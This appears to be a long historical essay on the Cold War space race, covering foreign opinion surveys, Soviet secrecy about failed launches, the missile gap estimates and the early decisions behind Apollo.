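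This is good evidence against the belief that the space race made the whole economy more inventive, but the study covers only part of what the government bought. Kantor and Whalley note that it leaves out spending at universities and at NASA's own centers, benefits outside manufacturing, and ideas that spread abroad. Universities accounted for 1.7% of the people working for NASA in 1965, against about 90% for private contractors. Leaving out that small share could still matter, since new knowledge often comes from basic research and spreads through students. The estimates also don't cover the education act, the National Science Foundation or ARPA. Kantor says the Moon program mostly sped up the use of existing ideas, and he would expect more from money spent on fundamental science.

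Evidence on that other spending is harder to interpret. College enrollment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, but the large generation born after the Second World War reached college age in that decade, and the proportion of young people going to college was already rising. Admirers of the education act sometimes credit it with the boom in graduates. Its loans and fellowships must have helped many students, but the national totals don't show how many of them would not have gone to college otherwise.

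The claim that Sputnik began decades of American scientific dominance therefore goes well beyond the evidence. American science was already strong in 1957, thanks partly to wartime research and to refugees from Europe, and the launch shocked Americans because they took their lead for granted. Sputnik did bring several years of unusually fast growth in research money, and some of the institutions outlasted that growth. But state-funded science need not make a country dominant, even when it brings lasting gains. Kantor and Whalley cite a study by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, which found that the towns the Soviet Union built for space and military research are still more productive and innovative than similar towns. The Soviet Union nevertheless lost the space race and collapsed in 1991.

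Kantor told his employer, Florida State University (2026), that the geopolitical benefits of the Moon program "were real", though he and Whalley did not measure them. In the American Economic Association interview, Whalley advised judging such a program by how much the country values completing the mission. By that standard, the case for the space race depends heavily on prestige.

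## What USIA surveys found about American standing abroad, 1957 to 1961

Prestige could justify the cost of a space program only if foreigners noticed who was ahead and treated the United States differently as a result. Eisenhower founded the United States Information Agency (USIA) in 1953 to explain American policy abroad and promote American interests. It ran radio broadcasts, libraries and exhibitions, and it also reported to the president on foreign opinion. Its head of research, Henry Loomis, compared the outreach to treatment and the opinion research to diagnosis, according to *Records of the U.S. Information Agency* (Orthmann 2009), a guide to the agency's files. USIA had an obvious reason to find good news because it was measuring the effects of its own work, but its officials gave their superiors a good deal of bad news about space.

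### How the agency measured opinion

Analysts could survey foreign newspapers and broadcasts within days of an event, in almost any country. They learned what editors, and in many places governments, wanted people to hear, but much less about what readers thought. Donald Michael thought American officials had also mistaken press coverage for public opinion at home after Sputnik.

Agency staff at posts abroad also sent in reports, which could include what local officials and journalists would say in conversation but not in print. But the staff's impressions depended on whom they happened to meet, and could not be expressed as percentages.

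Commissioned polls came closer to measuring public opinion. The USIA hired local firms, whose interviewers did not reveal that the American government was paying. In *Agreement Concerning Release of Public Opinion Poll Data*, the USIA official Adler recalled that Edward R. Murrow, the agency's director under Kennedy, told a House subcommittee in 1963 that people would answer less openly if they knew this. Murrow also feared that some results would embarrass the governments of the countries polled.

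The polls covered few countries. In December 1957 the agency reported on opinion in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany about the scientific and military strength of East and West. For a broader study of America's image, in October 1959, it used the same four countries. Elsewhere it often questioned narrower groups, such as Arab students or visitors to the 1958 Brussels fair. A good poll could measure how many Italians thought the Soviet Union led in science, but not how much they cared unless the interviewer asked, and its results didn't apply to India.

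### The first reports after Sputnik

Thirteen days after the launch, the agency completed an informal analysis of foreign reactions. NASA's historians draw four conclusions from the U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957):

- Many people accepted Soviet claims of scientific and technological superiority.
- America's allies worried that the balance of military power was shifting.
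- Soviet propaganda in general had become much more believable.
- American prestige had suffered a severe blow.

The claim about Soviet superiority is the weakest. NASA's summary places this reaction "in the United States", which is odd for a study of world opinion. That reaction also fits poorly with the American polls from that autumn.

The analysts also reported that "near-hysteria" in the United States was making friendly countries more worried. If Michael was right that most Americans stayed calm, foreigners were probably reacting to American senators and headlines. Some of the damage to American prestige would then have come from the American response, and Eisenhower's attempt to play down the satellite would have been more justified than his critics acknowledged.

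In the month Sputnik was launched, USIA was also compiling foreign press comment on Little Rock, Arkansas, where a crisis over admitting Black students to a white high school had drawn attention around the world. A general survey question about America's standing could not separate the damage done by Sputnik from the damage done by Little Rock.

That winter George Allen, the new director of the U.S. Information Agency, wrote in *The Post-Sputnik Posture of the United States and the Free World*, his instructions to posts abroad, that Soviet success had reduced confidence in American leadership. He believed that the Soviets were using this success to promote talks between the two powers alone, hoping to split the United States from its allies. He told his staff to present America as strong and getting stronger, but never as belligerent. He noted that people in many areas were already less concerned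 with who was ahead in the arms race than with "the prospects now for war or peace". Someone who told a pollster that the Soviet Union was ahead might therefore want the United States to negotiate rather than catch up.

### Opinion by region in July 1959

By the summer of 1959 the excitement had faded. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of U.S. and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) described less coverage, soberer reporting and audiences who openly discussed the propaganda value of each launch. People in some areas felt that the conquest of space would have no immediate practical consequences for them. But space still reached both literate and illiterate audiences as almost no other subject did.

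The analysts thought the most lasting change was in the reputation of the Soviet Union. Before Sputnik, people generally believed that it was far from challenging America in science, technology or production, but afterwards they saw it as a serious rival. American satellites had restored some confidence in American science, but not the belief that America was far ahead. Most observers now considered the space race close. They expected the lead to change hands repeatedly and no longer took any single achievement as proof of superiority.

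Opinion still varied by region:

| Region or country | Who led in space | Science or power more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Soviet Union, for now | American science still superior |
| Latin America | About equal | America had regained much, if not all, of its lost prestige |
| Japan | Increasingly seen as equal | America had the edge in quality, the Soviet Union in quantity |
| Southeast Asia | Near toss-up | Growing unease about being drawn into a war |
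| Africa | Probably about equal | Some thought the balance of power had shifted to the East |
| India | Soviet successes made the strongest impression | Soviet Union the world's scientific leader |
| Afghanistan and Pakistan | Soviet achievements dominant | Unclear |
| Greece | Probably the Soviet Union | American science still superior |
| Turkey | America had caught up and passed the Soviet Union | American science still superior |

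These judgments came without percentages, and the analysts admitted that they lacked reliable evidence for parts of the Near East and South Asia. The method could also affect the findings. Turkish commentators held that the United States, "caught napping by the crafty Russians", had since overtaken them, but most students surveyed at Ankara University said that the Soviet Union was ahead in space science. The analysts suspected that strongly pro-Western audiences were reassuring themselves, especially in countries that depended on American support. The students may also have differed from other Turks, so neither result establishes what Turks in general believed.

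Western Europeans judged American standing in space separately from American standing in science as a whole. Many blamed the Soviet lead in space on Washington's refusal to run an all-out program rather than on a lack of American ability. They felt strongly about this because their security depended heavily on American arms.

Allen gave Congress a gloomier account. Time reports in *Face the Race* that he testified that prevailing world opinion put the Soviet Union ahead in science and technology because of Soviet successes and American failures in space. In his own analysts' July 1959 survey, India was the only country where prevailing opinion clearly put the Soviet Union ahead. Time noted that Allen was also contradicting the administration, which still maintained that it was not in a space race.

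### The leaked survey of 1960

In the 1960 presidential campaign, Senator John F. Kennedy argued that American prestige had declined. His opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, answered that it was at an all-time high. The administration had survey reports on the subject but would not release them, even to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

On 25 October 1960, Senator John F. Kennedy read to a crowd from the front page of that day's *New York Times* (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Barrington School, Barrington, IL*, 1960). It reported that a secret government survey had found an "almost unanimous belief" abroad that the Soviet Union was the leading military power. People also expected it to keep its lead for the next ten years, and possibly to widen it. Kennedy asked how many people in Latin America, Africa and Asia would stay with the United States if they thought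 the Communists were stronger.

The survey was weak evidence on that question. It covered ten friendly nations in Europe and Asia, and none in Latin America or Africa, according to press reports in The Michigan Daily (1960), although the *Times* called it worldwide. Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, dismissed it as "an internal, low level staff paper". Reporters understood that it involved field reports from USIA employees. If so, the "almost unanimous belief" may partly have been what American officials thought their host countries believed. Kennedy quoted no question, sample size or percentage.

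Nixon and Kennedy also disagreed about the survey's date. Nixon had said that it concerned the period just after Sputnik. In *Excerpts of Remarks by Senator John F. Kennedy* (1960), from a second speech that day, Kennedy replied that the agency had carried it out that summer. By then the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a summit had collapsed, and Eisenhower had canceled a visit to Tokyo after riots there. Kennedy was right about the date, but the later date makes it harder to blame the result on satellites. Kennedy himself attributed the damage to the events of that year.

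Kennedy's aide Ted Sorensen later explained how the press got the material. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, quotes his account in *The Poll That Never Was* (1966), a speech attacking President Johnson. According to Sorensen, Kennedy's staff obtained copies of the agency's polls from someone outside it. To avoid being accused of mishandling secret material, Kennedy gave them to the *New York Times*, which printed them without revealing how it got them, and he then quoted the newspaper. The story he read at Barrington credited "reliable sources abroad". If it came from this leak, Kennedy was citing as news material that his own campaign had supplied. Sorensen also wrote that an Eisenhower aide asked Allen to announce that the polls showed American prestige at a record high, and that Allen refused.

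A week after taking office, Kennedy ordered the USIA to publish the polls, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Polls on U.S. Prestige* (1961). Ford says the polls attracted little attention because so much had already leaked.

Kennedy was less open with the polls from his own presidency. When reporters asked for recent polls after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the agency refused. It was still resisting in 1963, when one official told a reporter, "We are buttoned up." That February, Murrow and members of Congress agreed that committee leaders could see confidential polls on request but not publish them. The agency would normally declassify these polls after two years. The first batch released under the agreement covered only the first month of Kennedy's presidency.

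Some of the newer results got out anyway. According to Ford, someone leaked polls showing Kennedy's prestige rising abroad to the *New York Times* after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Senator Hugh Scott accused the agency of leaking a favorable poll to the Associated Press, and in March 1963 Murrow promised that it would never release polls selectively. By then, American newspaper readers had seen bad results that helped Kennedy's campaign and good results that helped him as president, so the published polls were a poor guide to the trend.

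### Whether the prestige issue was "phony"

Looking back at the campaign, Time (1963) called the issue "phony". It argued that most of the foreign polls had measured "the prestige of power", meaning how strong people thought each country was. The Soviet Union seemed to be winning in space and Democrats were warning of a missile gap, so foreigners naturally told pollsters that the Soviet Union was stronger. Time added that the Kennedy administration had since admitted that the missile gap never existed.

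Time was right that the candidates were using "prestige" loosely. Kennedy cited a survey about military power. Nixon replied that America was "first in education" and "first in science", and he could have been right about both without contradicting the survey. Three separate opinions were involved:

- *The lead in space.* By 1959 Western Europeans gave this to the Soviet Union, while Latin Americans thought the two countries about equal.
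- *The lead in science.* Western Europeans still gave this to the United States, and Indians to the Soviet Union.
- *Military strength.* The survey of 1960 apparently put the Soviet Union ahead in all ten countries.

In December 1959 the agency produced separate papers on Soviet and American scientific prestige and military standing. The July assessment, however, describes a clear tendency in all audiences to treat achievements in space as a measure of military power. This had some basis, but a satellite does not show how many missiles a country has built. People can also rate a country's military as strong without liking or trusting the country. When the agency polled abroad after the 1969 Moon landing, ratings of American military strength rose at least slightly in four places, but general opinion of the United States improved considerably only in France.

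"Phony" still goes too far. Kennedy told his audience at Barrington that he was talking about the willingness of other peoples "to follow us", not about popularity. A government deciding whether to rely on American protection could reasonably care more about American strength than about whether it liked Americans. If it acted on a false belief about Soviet missiles, the consequences would still be real. Time's more damaging argument is that the Democrats helped spread that belief. Their warnings about Soviet strength could lower foreign ratings of the United States, and Kennedy then used those ratings as evidence for the warnings.

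### Whether lower ratings changed what allies did

Kennedy claimed that declining prestige had already reduced American influence. He pointed out that the United States could no longer persuade a majority of United Nations members to oppose Communist China's admission, that the Organization of American States had declined to condemn Fidel Castro by name, and that the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East, had no Arab members left. But many newly independent countries had just joined the United Nations, and Iraq, the pact's only Arab member, had left after a revolution overthrew its king in 1958. Kennedy gave no evidence that American ratings had much to do with either change. His most direct evidence was a Singapore merchant who had told the Associated Press, "We intend to be on the winning side."

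Intelligence officials also suspected that opinion was affecting events, but they were more cautious. Looking back on 1957, a *National Intelligence Estimate* concluded that Soviet science and the publicized American satellite failures had led other countries to look closely at American power and guarantees. It also found that Soviet and Chinese influence was growing in parts of Asia and the Middle East, largely because of respect for the two countries' power and policies. An effect would therefore be most likely to appear in uncommitted countries, though the estimate does not separate Sputnik's influence from that of Soviet and Chinese policy.

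In March 1960 a CIA official circulated *Indications of Shifting Free World View of Power Balance*, a quick survey of whether the non-Communist world thought the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. He called the signs of such a shift in opinion "by no means conclusive". He thought the shift might have "enormous though intangible effects" on the Cold War, which would be hard to weigh against the cost of a space program.

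It is unclear whether an ally that loses confidence in American strength will move toward neutrality or cooperate more closely with the United States because it feels less safe. The analysts of July 1959 saw signs of both. In countries with American bases, Soviet propaganda played on fears of being dragged into a war, and some people expressed neutralist views. But newspapers in countries that relied on American forces sometimes welcomed American space successes extravagantly, and critics of American space policy in Western Europe wanted the United States to do more.

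A proper test of whether ratings mattered would compare countries over time to see whether those where confidence in America fell most were more likely to vote against it, restrict its bases or reduce military cooperation. It would also have to account for other causes, such as the events of 1960. Kennedy made no such comparison and named no ally that had changed a policy because of a satellite.

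NATO allies still cooperated on at least one military matter. On the night of 25 October 1960, hours after Kennedy had read out the story about Soviet military superiority, France and West Germany signed an agreement allowing German troops to train at French bases. The first units crossed the border the next day. French officials had reason to fear public anger only fifteen years after the Second World War, but they judged that the growing West German army, a central part of NATO's defenses, needed the space.

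## Soviet secrecy, hidden failures and the missile gap

Foreigners who put the Soviet Union ahead in space were judging by the launches Moscow chose to disclose. As PBS recounts, the Soviet government announced each success only after it happened. It usually kept quiet about failures but sometimes relabeled them. When the first probe to Venus got stuck in Earth orbit in February 1961, the Soviet press presented it as a successful "Heavy Satellite".

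The government also hid its engineers' identities. Soviet newspapers referred to Korolev only as "the Chief Designer", and the public learned his name from his obituaries in January 1966.

The Americans ran their civilian program in the open, so the world could watch their rockets fail. The Defense Department announced its first Moon probes in March 1958, nearly five months before it launched one. In recollections published by NASA (2013), the engineer who managed Ranger, a later series of Moon probes, praises Eisenhower's policy of allowing secrecy only where it was absolutely necessary.

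### Seven launches toward the Moon

NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions by Siddiqi, lists every Soviet attempt to reach the Moon in 1958 and 1959:

| Launch date | Result | Announced? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1958 | Rocket broke up after 93 seconds | No |
| 11 October 1958 | Rocket exploded after 104 seconds | No |
| 4 December 1958 | Main engine cut out after about four minutes | No |
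| 2 January 1959 (Luna 1) | Missed the Moon by 6,400 km | Yes |
| 18 June 1959 | Guidance failed and controllers destroyed the rocket | No |
| 12 September 1959 (Luna 2) | Hit the Moon | Yes |
| 4 October 1959 (Luna 3) | Photographed the far side of the Moon | Yes |

The public heard of only three of the seven launches, and all three looked like successes. Luna 1 was meant to hit the Moon, but it missed because an error on the ground made its upper stage burn for too long. The Soviet press called it the "Soviet Space Rocket", which gave no hint of a target, and could celebrate it as the first object to escape Earth's gravity. Someone who trusted the announcements would have calculated a success rate of 100%, but only two of the seven launches (29%) did what the engineers intended.

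A simple calculation shows why the announced record was so misleading. Suppose an observer cannot tell whether a rival has a good rocket, which works nine times in ten, or a poor one, which works three times in ten. The rival then announces three successes and no failures. If it announces every launch, the chance of that record is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 with the good rocket and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 with the poor one. The record is 27 times as likely with the good rocket, so it is strong evidence that the rocket is good. But a rival that hides its failures can produce the same record with the poor rocket by launching about ten times, so the observer can learn very little about the rocket's reliability from three successes. The observer will also underestimate the rival's effort. Anyone who thought the Soviets had used three Moon rockets instead of seven made this mistake.

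The United States launched six Moon probes in the same two years, and none completed its mission. Pioneer IV came closest in March 1959, but it passed about 60,000 kilometers from the Moon, too far for its scanner to work. Both countries failed on 11 October 1958. An American probe launched that morning fell short of escape velocity. The second Soviet Moon rocket took off about thirteen hours later and exploded, but newspapers could report only the American failure.

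The Soviet lead was real, although secrecy made it look larger than it was. The Soviet Union had two successes in seven attempts, while the United States had none in six. Luna 1 weighed 361 kilograms, including equipment on its upper stage, while the American Pioneer IV weighed 6. In 1966, the Soviet Union made the first survivable landing on the Moon and put the first spacecraft into lunar orbit. The film in Luna 3's camera, however, came from a CIA spy balloon that had drifted into Soviet territory. Soviet camera makers found it in storage at a military academy and realized that it could withstand heat and radiation.

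### Mars and the Nedelin disaster

The next four Soviet deep-space launches all failed. Moscow announced none of them, so anyone relying on Soviet announcements would have thought the run of successes was still unbroken. Two of the launches were Moon probes in April 1960, and one of those rockets fell apart so close to the launch site that the explosions broke windows. The other two, on 10 and 14 October, were the first attempts by any country to reach Mars. Vibration disabled a gyroscope on the first Mars rocket, and frozen kerosene blocked a fuel line on the second.

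A much worse failure followed on 24 October, when a new ICBM, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, along with many officers and engineers. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Soviet newspapers printed a short notice that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, with no details and no other names. Moscow Radio had broadcast the same story on 25 October, the day Kennedy spoke at Barrington about Soviet military strength.

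*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that remained secret for decades, describes how the agency worked out what had happened. Its analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, where engineers were building the R-16. The test range then went quiet for three months. Secret sources later reported an explosion that killed or injured hundreds.

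Some of this leaked. In December 1960 an Italian news agency reported that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people, and the *New York Times* repeated the story. The Space Review adds that an informant told the CIA about an order for 60 or 70 aluminum caskets. But independent experts in the West still lacked basic facts decades later. The explosion came soon after the best time to launch toward Mars, and The Space Review says the writer Jim Oberg, among others, guessed that a Mars rocket had blown up. The official Soviet press first described the disaster in 1989, in the magazine *Ogonyok*.

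### How the missile gap arose

The R-16 was important because the Soviet Union had almost no other usable ICBM. The R-7 had launched Sputnik and the Moon probes, but it made a poor weapon. It burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep the missile fueled and ready. Each launch site also needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for smaller missiles with storable fuel.

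American agencies did not know about that decision. They had watched the R-7 fly repeatedly and assumed the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. That assumption was the main technical mistake behind the missile gap, the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. The Gaither panel had already warned of the danger in 1957.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, claimed that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. In a paper that June, CIA analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun, although their agency had not found any operational ICBM bases.

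Some evidence already suggested that the Soviets were not in a hurry. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, reviewed the tests. It had expected the Soviets to fly 20 to 30 more ICBMs by July, but they had flown only 15 by the time it met. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace and not as a crash effort. But it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

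In February 1960 the intelligence agencies approved a forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961. They reached the low figure by assuming the Soviets were building missiles at one plant, and the high figure by assuming two. According to Parkinson and Potter, later analysis put the number of launchers in mid-1961 at four.

Even this forecast looked suspiciously low to some senators. In 1959 McElroy had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor as defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Lyndon Johnson summoned Allen Dulles to a Senate hearing to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles insisted that the main reason was better evidence. He left angry and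 intensified the CIA's work on the problem.

About thirty analysts joined a special task force that April. They could detect missile tests but could not find the bases that should have gone with them. American contractors helped them calculate that a force of 500 missiles would require, among other things, up to 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to see how the Soviets could have hidden an effort that large. Investigators from several agencies had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam.

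The Air Force replied, correctly, that the agencies had not looked everywhere. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that American intelligence had to prove a negative. Photographs of one base could have shown that a Soviet force existed, but ruling out a large one meant photographing nearly every place it could be. The U-2 had photographed the main test ranges but not most of the possible bases, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months of the controversy. On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected bases, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

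The next estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA predicted 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird suspect self-interest, since each service knew the estimates would affect its share of the defense budget. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force and consistently predicted the largest one. But self-interest alone does not explain the error, because the Army and Navy also overestimated.

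Politicians could therefore cite official forecasts when they warned of a gap. In October, Kennedy (1960) said in *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention* that American strength relative to the Soviet Union "has been slipping". Both he and the intelligence agencies were wrong about missiles.

Because the United States was more open, reporters covered its missile failures, which made the American program look weak next to the Soviet one. According to Bird and Bird, the United States deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959 and was ahead of the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably by 1959.

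### How satellites and a spy corrected the estimate

Corona, a secret CIA program that Eisenhower approved in February 1958, used satellites that dropped their film back to Earth. It gave the United States the broad coverage of Soviet territory that the U-2 could not. The government publicly called the satellites Discoverer, so the United States was also hiding the purpose of some of its space launches. Corona first succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though the pictures were less sharp. A flight in December took the first satellite photographs of an ICBM site.

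Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had offered to spy for the CIA and the British. In May 1961 the CIA circulated his report that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge ICBM program that hardly existed yet, though he also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His report alone did not settle the matter, but better satellite photographs that summer supported it.

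The agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 fell quickly. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum written that May, records the figures from August 1960:

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or joint figure | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 |
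| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

A memorandum of 6 September 1961 in the State Department records already calls the June figure "probably too high". The agencies issued their correction on 21 September, in an estimate available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now believed the Soviets had chosen to build few of the "cumbersome" early ICBMs. With photographs to work from, they predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The February 1960 forecast for the same date had been 350 to 450.

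The same estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. Khrushchev could do little to the United States with his ICBMs, but West Europeans had good reason to take his medium-range missiles seriously.

The new figures became public in stages. Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the most vocal commentators on the missile gap, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. On 21 October, Gilpatric (1961), in *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, presented the administration's official position to a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he lists 600 heavy bombers among the American forces and says that the United States could answer a surprise attack with at least as much force as the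 Soviets could use in it. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes his remark that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Kremlin boasts, though he did not tell his listeners about the satellites.

Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had concluded by February or March 1961 that any gap favored the United States. McNamara embarrassed the White House by saying so to reporters. He and Gilpatric may well have been right about overall strength, but that June the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. The administration also had a reason to speak more firmly in October. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric connects the speech to the Berlin crisis and to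 discussions with NATO allies.

### The Moon landing program that Moscow denied

The Soviet government hid a much larger project, its effort to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. It approved the program in 1964, three years after Kennedy committed the United States to a landing. The program depended on the N1, a rocket about as tall as the American Saturn V, with thirty engines in its first stage. Engineers launched it four times without a crew, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. Each time, it failed before the first stage had finished firing. In July 1969 it fell back and wrecked its launch pad, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off.

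After Apollo succeeded, Soviet spokesmen said their country had never intended to send people to the Moon. Reason's *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (1979) describes their claim that the real Soviet program had always used robots, which were cheaper. Two robotic missions in 1970 made this claim more believable. Luna 16 brought back lunar soil, and Lunokhod 1 became the first wheeled vehicle on the Moon. The claim also appealed to some Americans. Many leading space scientists had opposed the extra cost of sending people, and some conservatives doubted that Soviet engineers could build a Moon ship. Soviet publications did not acknowledge the landing program until 1989.

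American intelligence was much harder to fool. Satellites photographed the N1's launch complex during construction, then the rocket on its pad, and later the damage from the July 1969 explosion. American officials had been tracking hidden Soviet failures since the 1950s and had correctly identified the rocket lost in September 1958 as a Moon shot. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), a fuller text of the September estimate, counts 39 launch operations at Tyuratam in less than nine months of 1961, with many more failures than in any earlier period. Officials kept most of this secret, as Eisenhower had done with the U-2 photographs, so the American public heard about Soviet successes from Moscow but learned of very few failures.

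### What secrecy cost the Soviet Union

Khrushchev's exaggerations about his missile force gained the Soviet Union some prestige, but they also frightened the United States, which had the most money to spend on missiles. Bird and Bird write that Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at the same time. In his speech, Gilpatric said that the government had accelerated delivery of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM. The United States would have built many of these weapons anyway, since both programs had begun under Eisenhower. But a belief in Soviet superiority made it easier to ask Congress for more, and the Soviet Union then faced a larger American missile force.

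The deception also failed when Khrushchev needed it. He was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, partly through the threat of Soviet missiles. By the time of Gilpatric's speech, both governments knew that the United States was far stronger in long-range nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev was aware that the Americans knew this.

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to believe Moscow when it was telling the truth, as it was about the ICBM test of August 1957. Secrecy also became difficult to abandon. In Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, the Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov explains that his country first needed secrecy to stop others from catching up, and later to hide that the Americans had overtaken it.

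Soviet citizens paid for all this but could not judge whether the money was well spent. They could not ask why four N1 rockets had failed, because the government did not acknowledge that the N1 existed. This secrecy had begun to ease by the weekend in 1989 when *Ogonyok* published its account of the Nedelin disaster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, the Soviet news agency reported that same weekend that scientists had given up on a lost Mars probe, the second of a pair that had cost $480 million to launch, and some citizens were already calling for cuts in research funds.

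## Apollo as a race for prestige, 1961 to 1972

NASA's engineers already wanted a Moon landing in 1959, two years before President Kennedy called for one. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record George Low, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, recommending a landing as the long-range goal because it would be "easier to sell". Some of his colleagues preferred to fly around the Moon without landing. Low won them over within a month, and that December NASA published a long-range plan that put a landing after 1970.

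Eisenhower would not pay for a Moon landing. Logsdon reports in *Project Apollo* that a panel of the president's science advisers estimated in December 1960 that the Apollo spacecraft would cost $8 billion and a landing another $26 billion to $38 billion. When someone brought up Queen Isabella's support for Columbus, Eisenhower replied that "he was not about to hock his jewels".

Kennedy's advisers were skeptical too. Richard Neustadt, a Harvard professor, asked Kennedy whether the country should leave a race it was losing and spend the money on something useful. In March 1961 NASA's new head, James Webb, asked for funds to restart Apollo. Kennedy gave him more money for rockets but put off the decision on funding the spacecraft until the end of the year.

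### How the Moon became the goal

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later Kennedy met his space advisers. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, told him that catching up might take an effort like the wartime atomic bomb project and cost $40 billion. Kennedy said, "There's nothing more important." Hugh Sidey, a *Life* reporter whom Kennedy had allowed to sit in, reported the remark, so the president may have been speaking partly for publication.

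On 17 April a force of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and failed within days. Historians often cite both this defeat and Gagarin's flight as causes of the Moon program. Kennedy was already looking for a way to catch up with the Soviets in space on 14 April, three days before the landing, so the defeat probably added urgency to a search that Gagarin's flight had prompted.

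On 20 April Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a one-page memorandum. He listed four possible projects and asked whether there was any other "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about cost, working hours and rocket fuels, but not about scientific or military value. NASA replied two days later. Wernher von Braun, whose team built NASA's large rockets, sent Johnson his own answer on 29 April:

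| Project | NASA's answer | Von Braun's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in orbit with a crew | No chance of being first | Not a good chance; the Soviets could do it that year |
| Instruments landed on the Moon | The Soviets could do it whenever they chose | A "sporting chance" |
| Crew flown around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | A "sporting chance", unless the Soviets cut safety and sent one man sooner |
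| Crew landed on the Moon and returned | A chance, perhaps in 1967 | An "excellent chance", in 1967 or 1968 |

Von Braun based his reasoning on how much weight a rocket could carry. The Soviet Union had a rocket that could put 14,000 pounds (about 6.4 metric tons) into orbit, and he estimated that it could land about a tenth as much on the Moon. This was plenty for a radio transmitter but far too little for a person and a rocket to bring him home. Landing a person and returning him would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, and von Braun thought it unlikely that the Soviets had one.

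Von Braun's factor of ten falls within the range implied by a NASA study from June 1961. Its engineers calculated that a spacecraft flying to the lunar surface and back would weigh about 210,000 pounds in Earth orbit, 15 times what the Soviet rocket could lift. The weight would fall to about 110,000 pounds, or eight times the Soviet capacity, if the main ship stayed in orbit around the Moon and sent down a small lander, which would not have to carry the fuel for the trip home.

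The nearer projects all favored the country with the bigger rocket. A moon landing was so far beyond both countries that the existing Soviet lead would matter little, and NASA expected America's larger industry to decide the outcome. The Americans therefore chose, after the race had started, a goal they thought they could reach first. Von Braun had an obvious interest in recommending a project that needed an enormous new rocket, but he was right about the Soviets, who did not approve a landing program until 1964 and never got their N1 rocket to work.

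NASA also pointed out that the United States already led in weather and communications satellites. It admitted that communications satellites were "not as dramatic as manned flight", but they would directly benefit people all over the world. This lead did not help much because Kennedy had asked for drama.

Johnson reported on 28 April that a Moon landing had "great propaganda value" and was worth pursuing even if the Soviets got there first. In a reply that American Spacecraft reproduces, he told Kennedy that the public should hear how the country stood in the race. Congressional leaders were enthusiastic, and on 4 May Brooks (1961), the chairman of the House space committee, urged Johnson to seek "unequivocal leadership in Space Exploration". The next day, Alan Shepard became the first American in space on a fifteen-minute flight.

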